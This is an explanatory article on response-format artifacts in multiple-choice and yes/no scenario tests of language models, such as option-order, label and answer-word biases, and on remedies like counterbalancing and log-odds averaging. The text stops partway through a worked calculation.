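# Response-format artifacts in multiple-choice scenario tests of language models

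## What is a multiple-choice scenario test, and what is a response-format artifact?

A multiple-choice scenario test describes a situation, lists actions that a person in it could take, and records which one the respondent chooses. Employers and medical schools give such tests to applicants. Researchers now also give them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out what a model would do or advise when reasonable considerations conflict. But the recorded choice can depend on things unrelated to the situation, such as which action is listed first or whether the options are labeled with letters or with numbers. A response-format artifact is a change in the recorded choice that comes from the form of the question or answer, while the situation and the actions stay the same.

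Take a simple case, written out as a test item:

> You discover that a colleague has falsified a safety record. What should you do?
> A. Report it now.
> B. Speak to the colleague first.
> Answer with a single letter.

Reporting now protects whoever relies on the record, while speaking to the colleague first gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem. A person who picks A reveals a little about how they weigh these benefits, and researchers hope to interpret a model's choice the same way.

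### Situational judgment tests

Psychologists call this format a situational judgment test. De Leng, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of response instructions and response format on applicant perceptions*, describe its use in medical school admissions, where it measures qualities such as integrity and interpersonal skill that exams miss. Scoring usually relies on a key, often written by subject-matter experts, as *Situational judgment test validity* explains. Some versions ask respondents to pick one action, and others ask them to rate every action. Some ask what the respondent *should* do and others what they *would* do. *Construct-irrelevant item attributes* treats "should" items as closer to opinions and "would" items as better predictors of behavior. The 372 applicants De Leng and colleagues surveyed judged the "would" version easier to cheat on.

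Language models have taken scenario tests both with and without right answers. In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) built a new test. Psychologists wrote 20 police scenarios with six feasible responses each, one for every trait in a standard six-trait model of personality, and a language model then generated variants. The chosen response is supposed to indicate a trait, and there is no right answer. In *Artificial Professionalism*, Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots an official practice paper for UK doctors applying to specialty training and marked their answers against the official key. The chatbots averaged 66% of the marks. Most of the scenario tests that matter here are more like the police test, with no right answers. This makes artifacts harder to notice, because there is no accuracy score for them to lower.

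### From the scenario to a choice share

Turning the safety-record item into a number takes several steps, each involving a choice by the experimenter. The experimenter first writes a prompt template, the fixed wording around the scenario, which may also assign the model a role. Next, they set the order and labels of the options and add an answer instruction, which can require a single letter, require reasons first, or leave the format open. They then draw one or more answers from the model (sampling), classify each as "report", "speak first" or neither (parsing), and count the results.

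Whether to ask a question alone or alongside others is also a design decision. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, present software that makes each of these steps a replaceable module. They used it to simulate the answers of human survey respondents, and compared asking each question in a fresh conversation with putting the same questions into one prompt. With Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024, the single prompt brought the distribution of simulated answers about 8% closer to the human one. They found no significant difference in that effect for the larger Qwen and Gemma models from 2025. With some smaller models, the single prompt moved the distribution further from the human one.

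The count at the end is the choice share:

share of "report" = answers that pick "report" ÷ answers counted

A model's score also depends on whether refusals are counted in the total. Suppose a model answers the safety-record item twenty times, with twelve answers for reporting, four for speaking first and four refusals. The share for reporting is 60% if refusals are counted and 75% if they are dropped. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), which put about 225 two-option scenarios to twenty models, drops refusals and unreadable answers, and in a second analysis fills each gap with the item's most common answer. Only 1.8% of the English-language answers had to be dropped or filled in, but they were clustered, and for four of the models, between 5 and 11 scenarios produced no usable answer.

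### Token probabilities and written answers

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. At every step it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. An experimenter can therefore take the model's answer from the text it writes or from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

The experimenter can read the probabilities directly by stopping right after the prompt and looking up how likely the model is to begin its reply with "A" or "B". Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.54 and "B" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over openings such as "I" or "Sure". Rescaled to the two labels, that is a 60/40 split. This method needs only a single pass through the model.

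The other is the text. The experimenter lets the model write its reply and then works out which action the reply picks. Here a setting called temperature comes in. The software draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and temperature sharpens or flattens them before the draw. For two labels, with p for the original probability and T for the temperature:

p_T(A) = p(A)^(1/T) ÷ [p(A)^(1/T) + p(B)^(1/T)]

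At T = 1 the split stays at 60/40. At T = 0.5 it becomes about 69/31, and as T approaches 0 the model picks A every time. So a model that chooses to report in 100% of runs at temperature 0 may have only a slight preference for reporting or a near-certain one. Temperature 0 also does not guarantee identical text. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which a large open model, run 1,000 times on the same prompt at temperature 0, produced 80 different completions because of how servers batch requests.

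The two readings have often disagreed, even on which action ranks first. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared them on opinion-survey questions, using models from 2023. The label with the highest first-token probability differed from the written answer in up to 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and about 13% for the largest. Refusals explained much of the gap, but far from all of it. The answer instruction could also distort the probabilities directly. When the prompt included a dummy question that ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token reading was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under an instruction to begin with a single letter. The written answers were spread much more evenly.

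*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two fairly mundane reasons. The model may open with something other than a label, as in "I believe the answer is A". Or its first word may look like a label without being one, as in "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article.

More recent evidence also favors the text. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tried eight ways of getting a fixed-choice answer from ten open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) from 2024 and 2025. They asked each question with four versions of the option list, in original or reversed order and with or without letter labels. They then measured how well the answers agreed across versions, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the largest models,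 first-token probabilities scored 0.27, restricting the output to valid options scored 0.74, and having the same model classify its free-text answers scored 0.76. These models were predicting how particular voters would answer political questions, and Ahnert and colleagues leave open whether the result carries over to tests of a model's own choices. Still, first-token probabilities seem a poor measure for the safety-record item too, given how much they change with the format of the option list.

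Companies that sell access to models rarely expose full token probabilities. OpenAI's interface, Ahnert and colleagues note, returns probabilities for only the top 20 tokens. Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning, but by then the reasoning may have already determined the answer. A probability of 0.99 for "A" at that point depends on the reasoning in that run, and a second run could end with an equally high probability for "B". Measuring that variation requires sampling the whole reply repeatedly.

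### A model's share and a human share

Suppose 60% of a model's answers favor reporting now, and so do 60% of the people in a group. These percentages measure different things. The human figure is the share of people who favor reporting, and each person may hold a firm view and give the same answer next week. The model figure is the share of repeated draws from one system under one prompt, so it measures how consistently that system picks one action. If the model's answers split evenly, the same system is giving opposite answers to the same question, whereas a group of people can split evenly even if none of them is undecided.

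The two quantities also behave differently in practice. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, collected choices from ten people on each of 2,262 two-action scenarios and sampled 20 answers per scenario from each of 25 models at temperature 1. They defined agreement as the share of the more popular action, so that 50% is an even split and 100% is unanimity. Where people split about evenly, the models' own samples still agreed with each other more than 91% of the time on average. Treating different models as if they were different people did not restore the spread: one answer from each of ten models gave an agreement that never fell below 83%. Ten people per scenario is a small group, and some of the apparent five-to-five splits must come from populations that lean one way. That seems unlikely to account for a gap of this size.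 (The prompt also told the models to commit to one action, which rules out fence-sitting but does not dictate which side to take.)

Repeated samples carry a statistical trap too, because they add less information than their number suggests. Didenko and colleagues ran each scenario at least 30 times per model at temperature 0, and the answers barely varied. The standard correction divides the number of answers by a design effect:

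design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With their median ρ of 0.985 and 30 runs, the design effect is about 29.6, so 6,750 answers carry roughly as much information as 228 independent ones, about the number of scenarios. Running the safety-record item a thousand times would precisely measure how a model answers that item in that format, but would reveal almost nothing about its answer to a different case of workplace misconduct.

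### What counts as an artifact

A model's answer should change when the case changes in a way that matters morally. If the falsified record covers the brakes of a bus that leaves in ten minutes, reporting now becomes more urgent. If the employee already spoke to the colleague last month and the colleague promised it would never happen again, there is much less point in speaking first. A model that shifted toward reporting in either case would be showing judgment, and it would be more worrying if the model never shifted. Swapping the order of the two options, or relabeling them "1" and "2", gives no reason to choose differently, so any resulting change in the choice share is an artifact.

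To show an artifact, the answers have to change more often than they would by chance. A model with a true 60/40 split between two options at temperature 1 will give different answers to two identical prompts 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), which is the noise floor. If an experimenter samples one answer per prompt before and after relabeling the options, and half of the answers change, the changes are probably due to sampling alone.

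Artifacts distort scores most when they align with what the test measures. In the items that Didenko and colleagues released, the action that counts toward a higher score is the second option in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a word-based check could locate it, and the main run kept the order fixed. A model that slightly favored the second option would therefore score as more secular and as placing personal autonomy and equality further above obedience. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot found no substantial order effect, but the pilot's size and results are missing from their records, and they plan a rerun with both orders.

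Some score differences between formats are not response-format artifacts. Chatbots that took the UK doctors' test earned 80.3% of the marks on items that asked for the three best actions and 57.2% on items that asked for a full ranking, but the two sets of items also differed in their scenarios and marking. Random guessing would earn about 37% of the marks for picking three actions out of eight and only about 21% on the ranking items. Ahmed and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a marking scheme that penalizes near misses. To isolate an artifact, an experimenter has to hold the scenario fixed and change only the response format.

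The line between a response-format artifact and a legitimate change in answers is not always sharp. Changing "should" to "would" alters only one word, but psychologists treat the two versions as different questions, so a model that answers them differently is not necessarily making a mistake. Adding "do nothing" to the options changes the set of actions, so some change in how often the model picks each option is legitimate.

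The known artifacts arise from different parts of the item. Position pull is a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list, and label pull is a tendency to pick it because of its identifier, such as "A" or "Case 1". Rewriting the item as a yes/no question ("Should you report it now?") removes the list but introduces answer-word pull, a tendency to say "yes" or to say "no" whatever the question. A preference for the affirmative verdict can remain even after the experimenter has balanced words, labels and positions, and this is called verdict attachment. Forced choice, a format that accepts only the listed actions, can turn indecision into an apparent preference. If the format allows other replies, the experimenter must decide how to treat refusals, which decline to engage with the question, and hedged answers, which discuss both actions without committing to either. Surveys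 of people show effects similar to several of these. Rewording is the hardest to classify because a paraphrase can carry new content: "falsified" and "filled in from memory" may describe the same safety record but describe different offenses.

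## How do option order and option labels change the recorded choice?

In the safety-record item, "Report it now" is listed first and labeled A. If a model picks it more often there than when it is listed second and labeled B, the cause could be the position or the label. The usual check swaps the two actions but keeps the letters in alphabetical order. This changes each action's position and label together, so the check can't separate their effects.

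### Telling position pull from label pull

To separate the two, an experimenter has to move the letters independently of the actions. The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds. The log-odds of reporting is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model picks "report" divided by the probability that it picks "speak first". Zero means an even split, and a positive number means that reporting is more likely. The function σ turns log-odds back into a share:

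σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose the model's own preference for reporting contributes u = 0.4. Standing first adds p = 0.3 and standing second subtracts it. Carrying the letter A adds l = 0.7 and carrying B subtracts it. Two orders and two ways of assigning the letters give four versions of the item:

| Item as printed | Log-odds of reporting | Share for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| A. Report / B. Speak first | u + p + l = 1.4 | 80% |
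| B. Report / A. Speak first | u + p − l = 0.0 | 50% |
| B. Speak first / A. Report | u − p + l = 0.8 | 69% |
| A. Speak first / B. Report | u − p − l = −0.6 | 35% |

The usual check compares only the two versions that print A before B. "Report" is chosen 80% of the time when it is option A and 35% when it is option B, but half the gap in log-odds, 1.0, is the sum of the label and position effects. Swapping the letters while keeping "Report" first lowers the log-odds from 1.4 to 0.0, and half of that drop, 0.7, is the label effect. Moving "Report" to second place while keeping its letter A lowers the log-odds from 1.4 to 0.8, and half of that drop, 0.3, is the position effect.

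Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. They tested 20 models from 2023 on knowledge questions with right answers. For each letter, they measured how often a model answered correctly when the right option carried that letter, and took the standard deviation of those rates. A model that favored no letter or position would score near zero. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the letters, so that B or D might come first, barely changed this (5.1). If position had caused the unevenness, shuffling should have removed most of it, because each letter then appeared in every position. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the figure fell to 1.0.

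For GPT-3.5, the letters seem to have been the main cause, but deleting them also changed the answer from one letter to a whole phrase, which could explain some of the drop. The 30-billion-parameter Llama still had a pronounced position bias without letters. Removing the letters slightly increased the unevenness on some tests for two Llama 2 models, which suggests that the label and position biases had partly canceled each other out. The favored letter also varied between models. On 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters, the same 30-billion-parameter Llama picked A 35% of the time and D 16%, while GPT-3.5 picked C most often. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern even among models of one family, so an experimenter can't correct for label bias by assuming that every model favors A.

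Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested one explanation for why models favor certain letters. They gave models released between 2019 and 2023 questions from a US census survey, randomized order and letters separately, as in the table above, and read the answers from first-token probabilities. The models tended to favor the letter "A" more strongly than the first option, especially the small models. The researchers suspected that this was because "A" is a common first word in English sentences. When they replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often, the small models favored "I".

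This fits the problem with first-token readings described earlier, where the article "A" can be mistaken for a label. It also suggests an easy fix, using letters that rarely stand alone as words. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried this with letters such as R, S, N and L. Bias toward particular labels became somewhat less common, but without a favored letter, the models relied substantially more on option order.

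### Why near-ties suffer most

Most tests keep A first, so from here on b = p + l stands for the combined pull of the first slot, meaning the first position together with its label. The share for an action is then σ(u + b) when it is in the first slot and σ(u − b) when it is in the second. The same pull does very different amounts of damage depending on u. With b = 1:

| Preference u | Share in first slot | Share in second slot | Average of the two | σ(u), share without the pull |
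|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 35% | 58% | 60% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 97% | 98% |

With u = 4, reversing the list moves the share by four points, too small a change to notice. With u = 0.4, it moves the share by 45 points and reverses the majority. The model would then appear to strongly favor reporting if that option were listed first, but to lean against it if it were listed second.

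Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reordered the options for GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT. They used the right answers to choose the orders, so that they could find the best and worst accuracy that reordering could produce. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 84% to 97% on logic puzzles, where it normally scored 92%, and from 27% to 80% on abstract algebra, where it normally scored 57%. These are extremes, and a randomly chosen order would do much less harm. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that order matters when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options, and position then determines which one it picks. The gap between best and worst accuracy grew with the error rate, and many of the affected questions had near-synonyms as their leading options, such as "overpriced" and "expensive".

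The models also answered "yes" for over 94% of the affected questions when asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer. This is weaker evidence, since a model that tends to answer "yes" would give the same result.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026) provide more direct evidence in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. They tested 41 open-weight models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 12 benchmarks. They asked each question with its options in several orders and recorded a flip if the model's chosen option changed. They also measured the gap in probability between the model's top two options under the original order. In the median case, a question that flipped had a smaller gap than one that didn't about 85% of the time. The relationship also held among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so it isn't only a matter of knowing the answer. Ok and colleagues leave open whether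 the model's uncertainty causes the flips.

A small difference in probability can flip the recorded choice when the options are reordered. Asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, Phi-3-mini (a small Microsoft model from 2024) answered A whether A was "heat", "electrical", "solar" or "light". In the last three orders, "heat" still received between 32% and 44% of the probability, only slightly less than option A, so the content of the options still affected the probabilities.

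### The reversed praise scale

Option order can also change a model's recorded moral judgments. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a vignette by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, in which the chairman of a company's board makes a decision that has a side effect. Some runs described a helpful side effect and asked how much praise the chairman deserved, on a seven-point scale from "No Praise" to "A Lot of Praise". Almost every run chose the last option, whether the scale was printed in this order or in reverse. In the original order, 99.2% of 520 runs chose "A Lot of Praise". In the reversed order, only 3.5% did, and 96.3% chose "No Praise".

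Other runs described a harmful side effect and asked about blame. In these, 100% chose "A Lot of Blame" in the original order and 94% in the reversed one. The log-odds suggest that the pull from option order could have been the same in both questions, even though it changed most of the answers about praise and few of those about blame. Counting only the two ends of the scale, where nearly all the answers fell, the praise counts are 516 to 3 in one order and 18 to 501 in the other. These counts imply a modest preference for praise (u of about 0.9, or 71%) and a pull toward the last option of about 4.2. If the blame question had the same pull, its 94% would imply a u of about 7, which is more than enough to keep most answers at "A Lot of Blame" in either order. These estimates are rough, since one of the counts is only three answers.

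Park and colleagues reversed the option order in nine questions that had drawn near-unanimous answers. Six kept their near-unanimous answer and three did not. In almost all runs, the model still answered that it is impermissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. But the share of runs in which it chose a 1% chance of kissing a favorite movie star over a 1% chance of $50 was 100% when the kiss came first and 54% when it came second.

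In that last case the pull was toward the first option, while on the praise scale it was toward the last option. The pull therefore varies even within one model, so an experimenter can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere.

### Dilemmas and temperature

Designers of dilemma tests look for cases where both actions are defensible, so they tend to select near-ties. According to Didenko and colleagues, the scenario collection MoralChoice contains 687 cases on which annotators mostly agreed about the preferred action and 680 on which they had no consensus, and a later benchmark called STONIC kept only the 680 without consensus. That is a sensible way to study values, but it discards the items that would be least sensitive to option order.

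A dilemma that divides people may not be a near-tie for a model, though. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that a model's repeated answers mostly agreed even where people were evenly split. But high agreement within a single option order doesn't establish a strong preference, because a slot pull also produces it. With u = 0.4 and b = 2, a model picks the first-listed action 92% of the time. Only reversing the list shows whether the model favors the action or the slot.

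A low temperature makes this worse because it amplifies the pull toward the first slot along with the preference. At temperature 0 and with b = 1, the model chooses an action with u = 0.4 100% of the time in the first slot and 0% in the second, while it chooses an action with u = 1.5 100% of the time in both. Averaged over the two orders, a mild preference is then recorded as 50% and a somewhat stronger one as 100%, with nothing in between.

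### Averaging over orders

The standard remedy is counterbalancing, or presenting each action equally often in each position and under each label. With two actions and letters that stay in alphabetical order, this takes two prompts. How the experimenter combines the two results affects the outcome.

Averaging the shares for u = 0.4 and b = 1 gives (80% + 35%) ÷ 2 = 58%, while the share without any pull would be σ(0.4) = 60%. The average is too close to 50% because shares can't exceed 100%, so the pull raises the high share less than it lowers the low one. The error is small here, but with b = 4 the two shares are 99% and 3%, and their average is 51%.

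Averaging the log-odds avoids this:

[(u + b) + (u − b)] ÷ 2 = u

In the example, the average log-odds is (1.4 − 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.4, which converts back to 60%. Log-odds are infinite when a share is exactly 0% or 100%, which often happens in samples of ten or twenty answers. A common fix is to add half an answer to each count, but the result then depends heavily on that adjustment. Averaging log-odds isn't useful at temperature 0.

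The average share is how often the model would pick reporting if someone shuffled the options before each run. The average log-odds estimates what the model would pick if position had no effect, assuming that the effects of preference and position add together.

With more than two actions, full permutation runs every possible order, which takes 24 prompts for four actions and 120 for five. Cyclic permutation rotates the list instead (ABCD, DABC, CDAB, BCDA), so each of four actions appears in each position once in only four prompts. It doesn't balance which actions are adjacent, and B directly follows A in three of these four orders. This could matter, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that order affected the 2023 models most when the two leading options were at opposite ends of the list and least when they were neighbors. Zheng and colleagues got similar results with other sets of four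 balanced orders, which is reassuring at least for knowledge questions.

### Estimating the pull, or removing the labels

Zheng and colleagues wanted something cheaper than running every item several times. Their method, PriDe, estimates the pull on a few items and removes it from the rest. It treats the probability of each letter as a product of two parts:

P_observed(letter) ∝ P_prior(letter) × P_debiased(action under that letter)

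The prior is the model's inclination toward the letter whatever stands beside it. The method works as follows:

1. Take a small sample of items, say 5%, and run each in every cyclic order, recording the probability of each letter.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the orders. Every action has appeared under every letter once, so the actions contribute equally to all the averages. Any difference that remains between letters is the prior.
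3. Average the priors over the sampled items. For every other item, run the original order only, divide each letter's probability by the prior, and rescale so that the results add up to 100%.

In the safety-record example, A receives 80% when it stands for reporting and 65% when it stands for speaking first. The average log-odds of A are (1.4 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.0, which makes the prior 73% for A and 27% for B. Dividing the observed 80% and 20% by these priors and rescaling gives 60% for reporting and 40% for speaking first, the same answer as before. Because A is always listed first and B second, the "label" prior also includes any preference for an option's position.

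PriDe assumes that reordering the options changes neither the model's preference between the actions nor its prior. It saves computation only by also assuming that the prior is similar from one item to the next. Zheng and colleagues found that priors carried over fairly well between exam subjects. But GPT-3.5 favored the first option in one of Park's questions and the last in another, so priors may not carry over across a varied set of scenarios.

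PriDe also needs token probabilities, which companies seldom provide in full. Zheng and colleagues estimated them for GPT-3.5 by drawing 100 answers per prompt, which removes much of the saving. For a test with two actions per scenario, running everything in both orders only doubles the number of prompts, so PriDe seems hardly worth the extra assumptions.

Removing the labels is even simpler. The model sees the actions without letters and writes out the one it picks. This can remove the influence of labels, but not of position, and someone has to match the written answer to an action. Zheng and colleagues advised against removing labels because it usually lowered accuracy. Most of the loss came from open models, for which they compared the probabilities of whole option texts. GPT-3.5, which wrote out its choice, lost half a point on MMLU and gained about as much on a science test. So their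 objection is weaker for scenario tests that already read the model's written answer.

When GPT-3.5 was told that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias, the unevenness was 6.1, slightly above the original 5.5. Having the model reason step by step before answering reduced it only to 4.5.

### What the remedies change

A pooled count of how often a model picks each letter can mislead readers about whether a remedy has worked. Suppose a model sees 100 two-action scenarios, each in both orders. If it sticks with one action in 80 scenarios and always picks the first slot in the other 20, it picks the first slot 60% of the time overall. If it instead always picks the first slot in ten of those 20 scenarios and the second slot in the other ten, the pooled share is 50%, even though order still determines the model's choice in all 20 scenarios.

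Ok and colleagues turn this into an exact formula. If each option appears equally often in each slot, then

unevenness of the pooled choices = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the fraction of questions whose chosen option changes with the order. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the slots, calculated as the standard deviation of the slots' shares. In the example with a 60% first-slot share, the flip rate is 0.2 and the skew is 0.5, the maximum for two options. Their product is 0.1, which is the standard deviation of the overall slot shares, 60% and 40%.

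They compared PriDe with a method called the reversal product. It asks a question in one order and in the reverse order, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and picks the option with the largest result. Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding their logarithms, so with two actions this does the same thing as averaging log-odds. On questions with at least four options, the two remedies did different things:

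| Remedy | Questions that flip | Positional skew | Change in accuracy as the right answer moves between slots | Pairs of models that trade ranks when the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 points | 15.4% |
| PriDe | almost the same | about a third lower | 9.6 points | 15.4% |
| Reversal product | about a third fewer | about a quarter lower | 8.2 points | 10.6% |
| PriDe, then reversal product | about a third fewer | more than a third lower | 5.3 points | 10.6% |

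PriDe spread the order-dependent answers more evenly across the letters but only slightly reduced their number, so it is little help to a researcher who wants to know whether a model favors reporting in one particular scenario. The reversal product did make individual answers more stable, but it leaves some position bias in longer lists. Reversing four options pairs A with D and B with C, which cancels a bias that changes steadily from A to D but not a preference for the outer options over the inner ones.

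Greater stability also came partly from the model settling on wrong answers. Under the reversal product, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. In about nine out of ten of these new cases, the model had already chosen that wrong option most often across the orders. A scenario test has no answer key to reveal this. A remedy that makes the recorded choice consistent summarizes the model's leanings, which may still be slight.

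### Measurements on current models

All of those results come from open-weight models, but Ok and colleagues also ran a smaller check on three closed OpenAI models from 2026. They asked 535 MMLU questions with the options in four different orders and requested a one-letter reply. Gpt-6.1-sol changed its answer at least once on 3.6% of the questions, gpt-5.6-terra on 11.6% and gpt-6-luna on 34.2%.

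Much of the change in answers after reordering the options was ordinary sampling variation. When Ok and colleagues sent gpt-6-luna the identical prompt twice, its two answers differed on 16.8% of the questions. When the two prompts listed the options in different orders, the answers differed on 21.0%, so reordering added about four points. For the other two models, reordering changed answers about as often as repeating the prompt did (1.6% against 1.7% for gpt-6.1-sol, and 6.7% against 6.2% for gpt-5.6-terra). None of the three models showed a clear bias toward particular letters.

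This result is reassuring for exams and a reason not to assume that the large effects from 2023 still apply at full size, but it is much weaker evidence about dilemmas. When a model knows the answer to an exam question, u is large, and the arithmetic above predicts that order will hardly matter even if b is considerable. The model with the least consistent answers was also the one that reordering affected. A fair test of current models would use scenarios on which they are close to undecided and sample each scenario repeatedly in both orders.

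Ok and colleagues also kept the letters in alphabetical order throughout, so their study can't show whether current models respond to an option's letter or its position.

### What a balanced 50% can mean

Suppose a properly counterbalanced test finds that a model picks "report" 50% of the time. The per-order shares could be any of these:

| Share when "report" is first | Share when "report" is second | Balanced share | Likely reading |
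|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No preference between the actions, and no pull |
| 73% | 27% | 50% | No preference, moderate pull |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | The slot decides, and any preference is too weak to show |

A model that always picks the first slot gets the same balanced score as a truly indifferent model, though its answers give no evidence that it weighed the two actions and found them equal. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, picked one slot up to 92% of the time. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over option orders, the answers of models without chat training were close to uniform on every question.

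The log-odds can in principle recover a preference hidden by a strong pull toward one position, but most tests use too few runs to do this. If a model picks reporting in 99 of 100 runs when it is listed first and in 3 of 100 when it is listed second, the estimate of u is 0.56, or 64%. If one of those 99 answers had gone the other way, the estimate would be 0.21, or 55%.

For tests without an answer key, Didenko and colleagues recommend checking two measures across both option orders. The first is the share of answers that go to each slot. The second is the conflict rate, the fraction of items where the choice changes when the options trade places. The conflict rate can reveal position effects that favor different slots on different items and so cancel in the pooled share. Like any count of changed answers, it has to be compared with the noise floor.

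Counterbalancing also doesn't remove the effects of how each action is worded. In Didenko's scenarios, the second option is slightly longer than the first on average (73 characters against 68) and contains more hedging words. If a model favors longer or more cautiously worded options, reversing the order doesn't cancel that effect, which ends up in u and looks like a value.

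## What besides the judgment moves a yes/no answer?

A yes/no question such as "Should you report it now?" doesn't list alternative actions, but a model may still answer "no" for several reasons. The answer may reflect a judgment that speaking to the colleague first is better, a general preference for inaction whatever the alternatives are, or answer-word pull, which is a tendency to favor the word "no" regardless of the question.

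### Preferring inaction and preferring "no"

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested for it in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Their first study gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide. The other nine set a person's own interest against the group's, such as whether to save water in a drought. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models endorsed inaction in the moral dilemmas more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. In the other nine, the models were more altruistic than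 people.

When a question asks whether to act, a preference for inaction and a preference for the word "no" both produce a "no". Rewording the question separates them. 404 Media gives an example from the study, in which you're on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the meeting to help, and the other asks whether you stay in the meeting rather than help. Someone who prefers inaction says "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, while someone who favors the word "no" says it to both.

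A preference for inaction can also look like a preference for its outcome, since a person who stays in the meeting may simply think the meeting matters more. To separate these, an experimenter can change what happens by default. Suppose you have already written a report about the falsified safety record. In one version it goes nowhere unless you send it, and in the other it goes out tonight unless you cancel it:

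| If you do nothing | Question | Answer from someone who wants the record reported | Answer from someone who prefers inaction | Answer from someone who favors "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report goes out | Do you send the report? | yes | no | no |
| No report goes out | Do you hold the report back? | no | yes | no |
| The report goes out | Do you cancel the report? | no | no | no |
| The report goes out | Do you let the report go out? | yes | yes | no |

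The answers to all four questions together distinguish these respondents. A test that asked only whether you send the report and whether you cancel it could not separate a preference for inaction from a preference for answering "no".

In their second study, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas and recruited 474 new participants. Dolan reports that the models showed an omission bias and a bias toward "no", while people's answers stayed relatively stable. The same happened in a third study, which used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o may have been an exception, since Cheung and colleagues wrote in the abstract of an earlier version of the paper that it did not tend to answer "no".

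The fourth study looked for the source of these biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only been pretrained to predict text, one had been fine-tuned (trained further) as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, had been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes/no biases. Maier told Dolan that efforts to align the model for chat had induced them. That conclusion may be too strong, since the study compared versions of only one model family, and a pretrained model could also appear unbiased because its answers are close to random. Centaur learned from human choices, so we would expect it to lack a bias that people lack.

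### What a flipped question leaves unresolved

Suppose a model answers "no" both when asked whether to report now and when asked whether to hold off. It may have a bias toward the word "no", toward the last option listed, or toward rejecting whatever the question proposes. Any of these would produce the same two answers, because "no" rejects the proposal in both questions and is usually the last option in the prompt, which tends to end with an instruction such as "Answer yes or no".

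Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, designed a set of prompts to pull these apart. The basic unit is a flip pair, two prompts that pose the same decision but differ in one feature of the answer format. For the safety record, one prompt would ask "Do you approve reporting it now?" and the other "Do you oppose reporting it now?", with every other word the same. Reporting is a "yes" in the first prompt and a "no" in the second. Let p₊ be the share of answers that favor reporting when "yes" means reporting, and p₋ the share that favor it when "no" does. Then

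z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here p is a share and b is a difference between shares, though earlier both stood for log-odds effects. The stance, z, runs from −1 for always rejecting reporting to +1 for always favoring it. The bias, b, runs from −1 for always saying "no" to +1 for always saying "yes". Each cancels out of the calculation of the other.

To separate the word from its position, Huang also reversed the order in which the prompt lists "yes" and "no". Here is one flip pair in both orders, with invented numbers:

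| Order in the prompt | "Yes" to approving | "Yes" to opposing | p₊ | p₋ | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes or no" | 40% | 10% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| "no or yes" | 60% | 30% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The stance of 0.3 corresponds to a 65% share for reporting, the average of p₊ and p₋. Someone who asked only whether the model approves, with "yes" first, would have recorded 40% and concluded that the model leans against reporting.

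The two values of b then give the two effects:

position term = ½ × [−0.5 − (−0.1)] = −0.2

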